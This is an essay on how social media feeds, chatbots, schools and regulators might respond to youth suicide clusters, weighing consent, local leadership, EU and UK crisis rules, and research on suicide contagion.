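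Since October 2026, Meta has also alerted parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms on Facebook or Instagram (Broderick, 2026, *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches*). *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) adds that Meta will notify parents about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. After a death at school, many pupils will search repeatedly to find out what happened, so many of the alerts will concern pupils who are curious or grieving. Those alerts could still prompt a parent to ask how things are going, which may be worth a false alarm, but they could also teach pupils to search somewhere else.

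On several platforms, friends and other users can also report a worrying post to a safety team, which then contacts the person and offers help. However, 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* notes that Tumblr no longer responds directly to such reports.

Each of these measures covers only one company's apps, and a video that Instagram removes can be on TikTok minutes later. To deal with this, the Mental Health Coalition, an American group, set up a programme called Thrive with Meta in 2024, and Snap and TikTok joined as founding members. When one company finds an image or video that breaks its rules, its software turns the file into a numerical code called a hash. The company shares the hash, and the others can search their own platforms for matches and each decide what to do. Davis says that Thrive began with graphic images and videos, and with posts that show or encourage suicide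 or self-harm "challenges". The companies share no information that identifies an account or a person.

That makes Thrive the least intrusive of these measures, and a useful one if a graphic video starts to circulate after a death. Davis reports no results from it. Thrive also covers only a small part of what pupils at the school would see, since most tributes and rumours break no rule and so produce no code to share. The codes contain no information about the deaths, so if one company learned that the school had lost two pupils, the others would not find out through Thrive.

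## The view that companies should not steer moods without consent

If a company moved a memorial post for a boy lower in his best friend's feed, she would probably never find out, so she could not ask for it back or tell the company that it had misjudged her. Some people think this is enough to rule out any attempt to influence her mood without her consent, however kind the intention.

### The case for restraint

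Grief is a normal response to a death, not an illness. A girl who cries over a memorial video for an hour may be grieving in the way she needs to, and software that tries to reduce her sadness could work against her. Sadness is also a poor sign of suicide risk, because most pupils who mourn a friend are not suicidal.

Steering a user's mood is worse when the company hides it. If a teacher tells a pupil to put her phone away, the pupil can disagree. A hidden change to her feed that gets her to put it away gives her no such chance, and treats her as an object to adjust. One test is whether the measure would still work if the company told her about it. A pause on strangers' posts would still work, but a feed that cheered her up by making her schoolmates seem to be coping better than they are would not.

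If a company builds tools for emergencies that estimate which teenagers are fragile on a given night and shift their moods, it can also use those tools to sell advertising or keep teenagers on the app. If pupils suspect that software is searching their posts for signs of distress, they may stop writing honestly, and their friends would lose the chance to notice that distress.

Asking for consent would address the complaint about secrecy, but it does less to address the last two complaints. A pupil who agrees in September to let an app estimate her mood cannot know what the company will do with the estimate in March. Someone who takes those worries seriously will want limits on what the company may collect and keep, as well as consent.

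### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether the emotions in their friends' posts affected what they wrote themselves. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University during the study.

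Two experiments ran in parallel. In one, software hid some of the friends' posts that contained a positive word, and in the other it hid some that contained a negative word. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's ID. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and private messages arrived as usual. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so hiding positive posts removed more of the feed. Each experiment therefore had its own control group, which lost a matching share of posts at random.

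Software then counted the emotional words in over 3 million of the participants' posts. Hiding negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 percentage points and raised the share of positive words by 0.06. Hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words by 0.1 points and raised the share of negative words by 0.04. People wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so hiding negative posts led to about one fewer negative word for every seven people. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another.

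Kramer and colleagues concluded that moods spread through social networks. They call this emotional contagion, which is different from the contagion of suicidal behaviour. Because Facebook assigned people at random, the experiment shows that the feed changed what they wrote, but the researchers did not ask them how they felt. Someone whose friends all sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not simply copying, because hiding negative posts also increased positive words. But people matching the tone of a conversation would also write more positively when it became less negative. Word counts are also a crude measure of grief, since a tribute that tells a dead friend "I love you" would probably count as positive.

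The experiment did not measure suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so it cannot show whether Facebook put anyone at risk, or whether hiding sad posts would protect pupils at a bereaved school. Kramer and colleagues note that even their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That scale is at least as good a reason to ask permission as it is to intervene, because a company that can do so much good without anyone noticing can also do harm.

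Facebook did not ask the participants for specific permission. The paper counted their acceptance of the company's data use policy, required to open an account, as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, later published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that a private company did not have to follow the US rules on human research, and he stood by the decision to publish. But he was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

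The university did not review the experiment because a company had run it, and the company did not have to follow the research rules because it was not a university. A company that quietly re-ranked the feeds of a bereaved school could avoid both review and the rules in the same way. The paper also gives some support to the worry about other uses, since it describes the experiment as one of Facebook's regular tests of its ranking, in this case of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

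### Experiments on people who agreed

Jeffrey Hancock, who co-wrote the Facebook paper, later worked on a feed experiment that did ask permission. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,256 American adults installed a browser extension that re-ordered their feeds on X. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

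After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility, for example by supporting violence against the other party. For some participants the extension pushed these posts down, and for others it added more of them. People rated how they felt at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100, answering questions inside the feed. Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.1 points less angry and 3.7 points less sad. People who saw more were 5.1 points angrier and 4.4 points sadder. Neither change affected how calm or excited they felt.

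These effects seem to have been brief. A survey after the experiment asked about emotions while reading social media over the past week, and the researchers found no significant differences. Where the questions appeared during the experiment may explain some of this. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the control group got the question just after a hostile post, while the other group got it where that post would have been. The 5 points therefore reflect how people feel just after reading something hostile rather than how they felt over the week.

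Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 consenting adults either to their usual feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or to one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce political hostility. The study ran for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives had no significant effect on well-being. They also had no significant effect on whether people said the platform was making them angry, sad or disgusted, but this question was asked only occasionally and few people answered it.

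Participants also rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.04 standard deviations. Most of this difference came from two of the alternatives, both of which added posts from accounts that people did not follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced ones that people valued. Filling a grieving pupil's feed with cheerful clips from strangers could do the same.

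The three results are hard to compare. The margin of error in the X study implies that anger fell by at most about 0.3 standard deviations, or up to fifteen times the largest effect in the Facebook experiment. But participants in the X study reported their feelings within moments of a post, whereas Facebook counted words over a week. The researchers on X also moved posts chosen for their hostility, while Facebook hid any post containing a targeted kind of word. Across the three studies, effects were smaller when more time passed between the feed and the measurement.

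If hidden re-ranking has so little lasting benefit for mood, a company loses little by asking for consent first. This supports restraint only tentatively, because none of these studies examined bereaved people and the two newer ones included only adults. A small drop in distress at two in the morning might also matter more to a grieving teenager than to someone reading about an election.

The newer studies undermine one excuse for secrecy, that people behave differently once they have been told. Piccardi and colleagues gave participants only the essential facts about the study's purpose, and about three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, who helped lead the work, told Northeastern University's news service that the team removed no posts because of concerns about censorship. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*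 (2026), a study on the social network Bluesky, participants were told in advance that their feeds might look different, that they would get full details afterwards, and that they could then choose to keep the new feed. The study was about political norms and did not test mood, but a company could copy the procedure.

The X study also shows why people worry about what this power could lead to. The researchers used the same extension to make one group less angry and another angrier, changing only which posts it moved.

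### Samaritans Radar

A real case supports the fear that people will stop confiding. On 29 October 2014 the helpline charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free app for Twitter. The app searched the tweets of people a subscriber followed for phrases that might mean someone was struggling, such as "help me" (an example from The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll*). It then emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to offer support, but did not tell the person who had written the tweet.

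Samaritans had sensible reasons for this. Its launch announcement said that some people write about their distress online in the hope that someone will reach out, and that friends can easily miss a tweet. It also cited a 2013 study that found an association between rates of worrying tweets and suicide rates, but such an association cannot show that a phrase identifies a particular person in danger.

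Many of the objections came from people in the mental health community who used Twitter. According to Samaritans' account, they pointed out that the app monitored people who had never agreed to it, that bullies could use it as easily as friends could, and that people would start to censor their tweets. A petition asking Twitter to suspend the app gathered over 1,200 signatures. The charity replied that anyone could opt out by sending it a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*. But to opt out, people had to know that the app existed and identify themselves to the charity. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later, closed it for good in March 2015 and deleted all its data.

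The tweets were already public, but Radar changed who would be prompted to look at them, and when. A girl who posts at night that she hates herself may expect three close friends to see it, and may not want everyone from school who follows her to get an email about it.

At the launch, Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, warned that doing nothing could drive such conversations underground, but the critics thought Radar itself would do that. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* argues that the app alarmed the people it was meant to help. Radar ran for only nine days, too short to show whether people wrote less, so the case is better evidence that they feared being watched than that the fear silenced them. Even so, a tool that depends on people writing openly about distress needs their trust.

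In 2017 Facebook began using software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts, and its reviewers could ask emergency services to check on someone. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), the American law professor Mason Marks argued that companies were making health predictions outside the rules that bind hospitals and were keeping their methods secret. Marks also argued that people could suffer through leaked data, needless confinement or violent encounters with the police. In *Annals of Internal Medicine* the same year, Ian Barnett and John Torous called for more openness about Facebook's programme.

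A company could meet some of these criticisms without shutting such a programme down, by publishing how often the software is wrong and keeping the results from advertisers. Letting users opt out is harder, because someone who is planning suicide may be among the first to do it. Many defenders of restraint would accept an urgent response when a person says outright that they are in immediate danger, but that exception does not extend to adjusting the feeds of everyone who seems sad.

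### Does it matter that no feed is neutral?

The usual reply to this view is that companies already steer people. Piccardi and colleagues defend their own experiment similarly, arguing that re-ordering feeds again adds no extra risk because platforms already intervene in them.

The premise is right, because even users' own sharing favours some emotions over others. *Online propagation of emotions* (Nouri, Saraf and colleagues, 2025) traced over a million tweets and retweets after four celebrity suicides. Tweets expressing disgust spread quickly and widely and kept spreading, while angry ones spread quickly and then faded. The study covers what people wrote and shared, not what they felt, but it suggests that a feed based only on users' sharing will still spread posts expressing some emotions more than others.

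A company that cannot avoid choosing a ranking has a duty to choose one that it could explain to users and their parents, but this does not entitle it to steer them in secret. A school, similarly, has to seat its pupils somewhere and should have a seating plan it can defend. That gives it no right to assess each pupil's state of mind, move her accordingly and say nothing. Hidden changes based on a guess about one girl's mood need a justification beyond the point about neutrality. Piccardi and colleagues still asked their participants for consent.

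The same reply also weakens the case for simply leaving the feed alone. Few pupils gave meaningful consent to a ranking built to hold their attention. If a company needs permission to show a grieving girl fewer posts about despair, it presumably needed permission to show her more of them. The demand for consent therefore applies first to the ordinary feed. It also permits a safer default, provided that the company announces it, applies it to everyone of the same age and does not score anyone's mood.

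### Asking a teenager in the first days

Consent can take several forms, and they ask very different amounts of a girl whose friend died on Tuesday.

| Arrangement | What she has to do | Main problem in the first days |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden change | Nothing | She cannot object, and may think her friends have stopped caring |
| Announced change | Nothing | She may miss the notice, and cannot refuse |
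| Opt-out | Notice the change and switch it off | Her silence counts as agreement |
| Opt-in | Accept an offer | If she is too upset to answer, she gets nothing |
| User-set controls | Find the settings and decide what she wants | It asks the most of her when she has the least energy |

Controls that a user sets herself respect her best. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) explores letting people describe in their own words the feed they want, partly so that they can avoid distressing posts, since people differ in what they find harmful. This suits grief, because one friend may want to see every photograph of the boy who died and another may not be able to look at any this week. The technology is close. Michael Bernstein, senior author on the X study, told Stanford University (2025) that the study's method could let users as well as researchers shape feeds. But very few fifteen-year-olds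 will write instructions for a feed on the night a friend dies.

Opt-in has a milder version of the same problem. If the choice is buried in a menu, most pupils will never see it. If the company messages the whole school offering to hide posts about the death, it will break the news to pupils who had not heard. It would be better to put a button directly under a post about the death already on the girl's screen, offering to show her fewer posts like it for two weeks. She can accept with one tap and undo it with another. The company does not have to guess whether she is grieving, and nobody learns of the death from the button. A choice made in shock is not very considered, which is a good reason for it to expire by itself.

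Pausing strangers' posts by default, with an announcement and an easy opt-out, would probably work better than waiting for her to choose, because it would also protect pupils who are too upset to press anything. The company should leave her friends' posts where they are unless she asks. Anything that depends on an estimate of her mood, as RankAid does, should require her clear consent, preferably given before the crisis.

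A chatbot can get consent more easily than a feed can, because it can ask. If a user writes that her friend has just died, the chatbot can ask whether she wants to talk about her friend or think about something else for a while, and she can change her mind a minute later. A gentle reply to her message is not hidden steering. But the company would be steering her secretly if it stored an estimate of how fragile she was and used it, without telling her, to shape later conversations or her feed.

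## The view that local responders should lead

Some people think the adults who already look after a grieving girl (her family, her school, local clinicians and the health department) should direct the whole response to a suicide cluster. She can tell a chatbot what she wants to talk about, but she cannot arrange counselling for a school of 900. Feeds and chatbots would supply what these adults ask for and start no special measures of their own. Ordinary safety rules would still apply, so a chatbot would help a pupil who says she is suicidal without waiting for the head teacher's permission.

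### Why local people should decide

When a boy has died by suicide, software may not detect that a girl was his close friend if she never followed him online, but her form tutor knows they were close. The tutor can notice that she has missed two days of school, phone her mother and walk her to a counsellor. A company can show her a helpline number, but it will rarely find out whether she called.

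This argument holds whether a cluster is due more to contagion or to assortative relating, because the school can influence how pupils hear about a death and can also find the friends who need help. The other three views depend far more on how much the posts pupils see affect their risk.

A company acting alone can also disrupt the local response. Ivey-Stephenson, Ballesteros and colleagues (2024), in *CDC Guidance for Community Response to Suicide Clusters, United States, 2024*, suggest that a school first tell the closest friends of the student who died privately, and then tell the other students in small, closely supervised groups. A feed can disrupt this plan by showing one of those friends a tribute before the school has told them about the death.

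Local responders also have to answer for what they do. A parent who thinks the school handled a death badly can go and see the head teacher, but very few parents would know whom to contact about the formula that ranks posts in a feed.

### The CDC's plan, step by step

The CDC first published advice on responding to clusters in 1988, before social media existed. Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues updated it but do not discuss chatbots. They write mainly about point clusters and expect each community to adapt the plan to its own culture and resources.

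Planning starts before anyone has died, because a community in shock feels it must act at once and may do something well-meant but premature. A lead agency, often the health department or a tribe, sets up a committee with members from schools, mental health services, local government and other sectors. One staff member becomes its liaison. The committee lists local services, agrees who will do what and finds at least one suicide expert. Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues also want it to hear from young people and a local journalist.

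At this stage a company could confirm the liaison's identity in advance and give them a contact point that works at night and at weekends. Otherwise, an employee who receives an email about two deaths on a Saturday night has to work out whether it came from a health department or a hoaxer.

Next, the committee decides whether there is a cluster to respond to. The liaison may hear of one from a coroner, a school administrator or a hospital monitoring system, and soon calls a meeting. The committee can act on a suspected cluster, a worry about contagion, or a shared source of distress such as many families losing their homes. There is no formula for this decision, and preventive steps may make sense after a single suicide. *CDC Guidance for Community Assessment and Investigation of Suspected Suicide Clusters* (Trinh, Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues, 2024) covers the statistical work separately,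 and that work can go on at the same time. A company could tell the committee whether a rumour about the school is spreading on its app, giving totals but no names, but on this view it would leave the decision to the committee.

The committee's education representative then contacts the schools, other members contact their own sectors, and all of them give the same message. One person makes sure the media spokespeople don't contradict each other. Companies could help most by sharing a single channel for requests, because pupils use several apps and a liaison dealing with two deaths has no time to fill in a different form for each company.

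Supporting the bereaved begins with finding the people most likely to need help. They include relatives, current and former partners, close friends and classmates, as well as people who have attempted suicide before or have little support. Teachers and students can suggest names, and a trained counsellor can interview those people. Some will refuse because they fear involuntary treatment, so Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues also want everyone to know about the 988 lifeline.

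For these pupils, a chatbot could say that a counsellor is in the school library until six, which is more useful than a national number alone. But the information has to be current. Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues warn that the number of counsellors does not always rise with demand. Suppose 90 of the 900 pupils each want half an hour, and two counsellors can each offer six hours a day. Seeing everyone will take nearly four days. If the chatbot sends all 90 on the first afternoon, most will have to wait or leave without being seen. The school must be able to change the listing within minutes, and the listing should expire unless someone renews it.

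The committee gives the media accurate information quickly and avoids glorifying the person who died. It also avoids speaking ill of them, because that would hurt the family and could isolate pupils who see themselves in that person. Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues warn that well-meant memorials can have serious unintended consequences, so they want the committee to help people plan them. They also suggest that the committee use social media to correct rumours, share stories of recovery and answer questions almost immediately.

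A feed could show those answers prominently and pause recommendations of rumours. If pupils are sharing a claim that a third student has died, the feed could stop for a day recommending posts that repeat it while the school checks, but leave them on the pages of the people who wrote them. A chatbot could reply that it has found no confirmation and link to the school's statement. Because the claim may turn out to be true, the pause has to be short, and the company should not label the posts false.

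The final stage involves addressing longer-term problems that the deaths had in common, making the surroundings safer and reviewing the response. The plan contains no test for when to end the response. That hardly matters for counselling, which can taper off over months, but it matters for software because a hold on posts that starts in March may still be running in June without anyone noticing. Every special measure in a feed or chatbot therefore needs an end date from the start.

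A company could also tell the reviewers how many people saw a notice and how many used it. The reviewers would welcome these figures because, as Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge, there is less evidence on how to respond to clusters than on how to prevent suicide in general.

### The #chatsafe postvention pilot

La Sala and colleagues ran a small pilot of one part of such a plan, sending young people prevention material through social media after a suicide. The pilot took place in Australia in 2020 and 2021 and had 266 participants aged 16 to 25. All of them knew of someone who had died by suicide or attempted it in the previous two years, and about three-quarters were young women.

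Each participant received one #chatsafe post a week for six weeks, as a direct message on Instagram, Facebook or Snapchat, along with details of support services. The first post introduced the guidelines. Others covered content warnings and safe language, two suggested taking a break from social media, and the last showed how to check on a friend. Participants liked the last post best and the second of the two posts about taking a break least, which may be relevant to companies planning similar prompts.

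| Change after six weeks | Improved | No real change | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling able to step in when someone online seems suicidal | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| Intending to step in | 43% | 30% | 27% |

La Sala and colleagues suggest that some people whose intention fell may have learned to leave or report an unsafe conversation instead of joining it. That is possible, but the questionnaire could not distinguish them from people who had become discouraged. Among those who had liked, shared or created posts about suicide, the proportion who checked their own posts for unsafe content rose from 65% to 83%. The researchers recorded no adverse events.

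The pilot had no control group, so it cannot show that the posts caused any of this. The participants with the lowest initial scores were the most likely to improve, but some would have improved anyway, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a more typical one. The share of participants who had seen no suicide-related content in the past four weeks also rose, from 28% to 44%, although the researchers had not changed their feeds. Participants may have become better at avoiding such content, or a bad period may have passed.

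Of the 454 people who completed the first survey, 188 dropped out of the analysis, and they may have included those who found the posts upsetting or useless. The pilot did not measure suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also did not record how recent each loss was, so it gives little guidance on the first week after a death. The pilot still makes it more plausible that a school could send such posts without upsetting most recipients.

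#chatsafe has since distributed the material after youth suicides in three Australian states and New Zealand, reaching at least 800,000 young people. Most of them can hardly have known the people who died. A campaign that wide has to avoid spreading news of the deaths it responds to, as well as the flooding that WHO warns against.

### Who may start and end special measures

The CDC's committee can start its own plan, but it has no power over a technology company, which can ignore its emails. The EU and the UK both have crisis rules for online platforms, but neither set of rules fits the school's situation.

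The EU's Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, has two crisis provisions. One of them, Article 36, applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require such a company to assess whether its service adds to a serious threat, take measures in response and report back. The company chooses the measures. They can last three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more.

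A crisis under Article 36 has to involve extraordinary circumstances and a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Act's examples are wars, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics. Two deaths at one school would almost certainly not qualify. A mass cluster after the death of someone famous across Europe would be more likely to qualify, but the most dangerous days might be over before the regulators and the Commission both acted.

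Article 48 covers voluntary crisis protocols, which companies draw up with the Commission's help. It too is limited to extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health, but the threat doesn't have to cover a significant part of the EU, so it could allow a protocol on mass clusters. The Commission is preparing a protocol for responding to major cases of information manipulation, not clusters, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

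The Act's duties that apply whether or not there is a crisis are more relevant to the school. Under Articles 34 and 35, very large platforms must assess at least once a year how their services, including their recommender systems, may harm minors, public health and people's mental well-being, and must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. However, these duties don't give the school any say over the feed.

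Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, considered including suicide content in its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) but left it out. The protocol recommends that certain services where users share content write a crisis plan, name a response team and review the crisis afterwards. It defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation, which can be local, that seriously threatens public safety and is closely tied to a surge in particular kinds of content. Each company decides whether a crisis has begun, and the special response ends when the crisis does, or after 90 days at the latest.

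The kinds of content that count are terrorism, hate, harassment, stalking, threats and abuse, and foreign interference. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026), which went before Parliament in June, lists abuse, hate and certain violent content for services that children use. Neither list includes suicide, so a suicide cluster would not qualify on its own. The measures would usually not cover a private chatbot conversation either, because they apply to a generative AI service only if it is also a service where users share content.

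Ofcom explains that suicide and self-harm content is a persistent problem that needs routine, long-term work, and it consulted separately on strengthening that work. This is reasonable for the content in general but less so for clusters, which are by definition temporary. Hate and harassment are also persistent online, and Ofcom included them because a crisis can make them suddenly worse. Posts about suicide can also suddenly get worse after a second death at a school.

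| Arrangement | Who starts special measures | When they end | Would the school qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC guidance | The local committee | No fixed limit | Yes, even on suspicion |
| EU, Article 36 | The Commission, if the regulators' board recommends it | After three months, or up to six with an extension | Almost certainly not |
| EU, Article 48 | Whoever the protocol names | When the protocol specifies | Probably not |
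| UK, Ofcom | Each company | When the crisis ends, or after 90 days | No |

For now, a school and a company would have to agree their own crisis protocol. Article 48 offers a good outline. A protocol under it must define the emergency, give each participant a role, set out how the measures start and how long they last, and protect free expression. Cost is a poor excuse for not having a protocol, since Ofcom estimates that a large company would spend between £4,600 and £10,900 preparing its plan.

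The protocol could also divide authority by type of measure. The liaison could add information, such as a notice about counselling, without the company's agreement. Putting a hold on other people's posts would require both the liaison and the company to agree. The hold would lapse after a few days unless both renewed it, and either could end it sooner.

### When nobody suitable can lead

Some places will have no committee when a second pupil dies. Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues suggest that communities that lack expertise ask their state's suicide prevention coordinator to help them find an expert, and offer counselling by phone or video. A national body could go further by providing a contact for companies and acting for any town that has no team. Until one exists, a strict rule that AI systems take no initiative would mean that feeds in these towns keep ranking posts as usual, including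 memorial videos and posts about despair. The local view needs a safer default for these places, such as pausing posts from strangers and telling users about the pause.

This view is harder to apply to communities that exist only online. In the #chatsafe pilot, 12% of participants knew the person who had died or attempted suicide only through the internet. Members of a gaming group spread across nine countries have no head teacher, coroner or health department in common to lead the response when one of them dies. The group's moderators are the closest equivalent to local responders, since they know who was close to whom and can post a message that members will trust. But they are often volunteers, and may be teenagers who have just lost a friend themselves. The platform company would have to give them trained help and take over if they cannot cope.

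Officials can also be slow, or have something to hide. A committee needs at least a few hours to meet, while a rumour can spread through a school in minutes. A school or psychiatric hospital that fears blame for a death may be tempted to call a true post a rumour. People often fear giving officials this kind of power. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, and other organisations raised serious concerns about the EU's crisis mechanism when the Commission proposed it in closed-door negotiations. Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation feared that its measures would let the government declare a crisis, and Ofcom replied that each company would make that decision itself.

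The CDC's plan offers some protection, because several sectors share the decisions and because it warns that playing down a crisis weakens community leaders' authority. Under the proposed protocol, a liaison could also post a counselling notice at once, without waiting for a full meeting, and an official who wanted posts held back would have to persuade somebody outside the school. The company should also refuse to hold posts that criticise how an institution treated the person who died.

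### Telling a company about the deaths

When the liaison asks a company for help, the company will often already have the boy's name, because pupils are posting it. But an official request confirms that the death was a suicide, which the family may not have told anyone. With the name and the school, the company could also identify the boy's closest friends, which would give it a list of grieving teenagers.

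The liaison can avoid much of this by sending less. A notice about counselling needs only an area, information about the service and an end date. A hold on rumours needs more, usually the name of the school or the person, so the company should restrict those details to a small team and delete them when the hold ends. The family should have a say before the liaison shares that information.

A notice with no names can still reveal a death if it appears only on phones near one school, because pupils will guess why it was sent. Sending it to the whole county may alarm thousands of people who had not heard about the death. The safest wording would offer support to anyone having a hard time without mentioning a death, since the pupils who need it will know what it is about.

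Public reporting requirements make this harder. The EU must publish any decision under Article 36, and an Article 48 protocol must provide for a public report on the measures. Such publicity is appropriate in a pandemic, but a public report about one school would draw attention to the deaths. Companies could instead publish a yearly count of requests and refusals without naming places, and let an independent reviewer read the details in private.

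## How much suicidal behaviour spreads

Agreeing on a crisis protocol takes time, and holding people's posts restricts what they can share. Both are easier to justify if one death meaningfully raises the risk of others. The evidence that it does is much stronger for a famous person's death than for two deaths at one school.

### The first studies

*The Social Roots of Suicide* recounts that the sociologist Émile Durkheim, whose book on suicide appeared in 1897, denied that contagion plays a part in it. In 1974 another sociologist, David Phillips, published evidence against Durkheim's view. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) credits Phillips with finding that suicides rose across the United States, and in Britain, after widely publicised suicides. Phillips named this the "Werther effect". The evidence is more persuasive because the rises were temporary. Unemployment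 can raise a country's suicide rate, but it would not repeatedly do so just after a big news story and then stop.

The closest thing to a direct test for a school predates social media. In *Newspaper coverage of suicide and initiation of suicide clusters in teenagers*, Gould, Kleinman and colleagues studied 48 clusters among Americans aged 13 to 20 between 1988 and 1996. They matched nearly every cluster with two communities in the same state where a young person had died by suicide but no cluster had followed. They counted newspaper stories about suicide between the first and second deaths in each cluster, and over the same number of days in the matched communities.

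The cluster communities averaged 7.42 stories, compared with 5.14 in the others. Stories in the cluster communities were also more likely to be on the front page, to have the word "suicide" or the method in the headline, and to describe the person and the death in detail. WHO now asks journalists to avoid all of these practices.

Story counts varied so much from place to place that, in a simple comparison of the two averages, the gap could easily be due to chance. Gould and colleagues got a far stronger result from a regression model, so their finding depends heavily on whether that model suits the data. The medical news site 2 Minute Medicine also notes that the researchers could not determine how much news the young people who died had seen. In addition, a town where several teenagers have recently attempted suicide gives reporters more to write about and is at higher risk of another death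 whatever they write.

### After a famous person's death

Researchers argued about the Werther effect for decades, partly because many studies did not find it. The sociologist Steven Stack combined 55 studies of news coverage of real suicides and found that only 36% showed an apparent effect. But he recorded only whether suicides went up, not by how much. If the true rise is about 10%, many small studies will miss it.

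*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun, Stack and colleagues, 2020) instead pooled the sizes of the changes in suicides. It includes 31 studies that compared suicides before and after media reports, and its main results use the 20 with a moderate risk of bias.

| What the media did | Studies | Change that followed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
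| Reported a celebrity's death by suicide | 14 | 13% more suicides | 8% to 18% more |
| Reported the method the celebrity used | 11 | 30% more suicides by that method | 18% to 44% more |
| Published one more article about suicide of any kind | 5 | 0.2% more suicides | 0.3% fewer to 0.8% more |

The studies of celebrity suicides typically covered the four weeks after the death. The United States had about 115 suicides a day in 2014, so a 13% rise over four weeks would mean about 420 more deaths. If pupils have the average risk for young Australians, the same rise would add about one death for every 1,600 schools of 900 pupils. No head teacher could notice a rise that small, but a feed can reach pupils at all of those schools.

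The 30% figure should not be added to the 13%, because it covers only deaths by one method. If that method accounts for a quarter of all suicides, a 30% rise in deaths by it raises the total by 7.5%. Some of those people might also have died by another method if they had not read about this one. But switching between methods can't explain the whole increase, because total suicides rose as well.

The 13% estimate may be a little high. Studies with small or null results seem to be missing from the literature, perhaps because nobody published them. Three of the 14 studies were about the American actor Robin Williams, and including only one of them lowers the estimate to 10%. The results varied widely, though. Suicides rose by 17% in studies of entertainers, but by 8% in studies of other public figures, some of whom were regional politicians few people would have recognised. For a very famous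 entertainer, 13% could therefore be too low.

The result for ordinary coverage matters more to the school, because the pupils who died were not famous. It is less reassuring than it looks, because it is the estimated effect of a single article, usually on the following day. If the effect of each article compounds, ten more articles could mean anything from a 3% fall to an 8% rise in suicides. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also note that these studies mixed harmful stories with harmless and helpful ones, which could hide the effect of the harmful ones.

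Ha and Yang used daily figures from South Korea, which let them rule out coincidence more convincingly than studies that use monthly figures. They examined the days around 13 celebrities' deaths by suicide, using data on 189,985 suicides from 2005 to 2018, an average of 37 a day. They adjusted for factors including the season, the day of the week, the weather, share prices and unemployment. Suicides did not change notably in the ten days before a celebrity's death. They were 16% higher the day after, though that estimate alone narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and 29% higher on the fourth day. The increase averaged 19% over ten days, or about 70 additional deaths for each celebrity.

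Ha and Yang then checked whether people were reacting to the loss of someone they admired rather than to the suicide. They repeated the analysis for celebrities who had died of illness or in accidents, and found no rise. They also found none when they moved the suicide dates in the analysis 30, 60 or 90 days later. Leaving out any one of the 13 celebrities made little difference. These checks make it hard to attribute the rise to anything except the suicides and the news about them.

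How long the rise lasts is less certain. Suicides were 14% higher on average over 40 days, which implies a rise of about 11% in the second half of that period. But the test that moved the dates by 30 days covered much of the same period and found no significant change.

Suicides rose most steeply among people aged 10 to 29, by 34% over ten days, and little or not at all among those over 50. Yet young Koreans accounted for only about a fifth of the additional deaths, because their usual suicide rate is much lower than that of older people. Default limits for teenagers, like Meta's, would therefore miss most of the people at risk in a mass cluster like this.

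Celebrities who received more than 1,200 online news articles had a larger effect than those with fewer. This suggests coverage matters, but the most heavily covered celebrities were probably also the most loved. Ha and Yang also cite a Japanese study by Ueda and colleagues, which found a rise only after deaths that drew a large reaction on Twitter. That finding has the same weakness, since people post more about someone who meant more to them.

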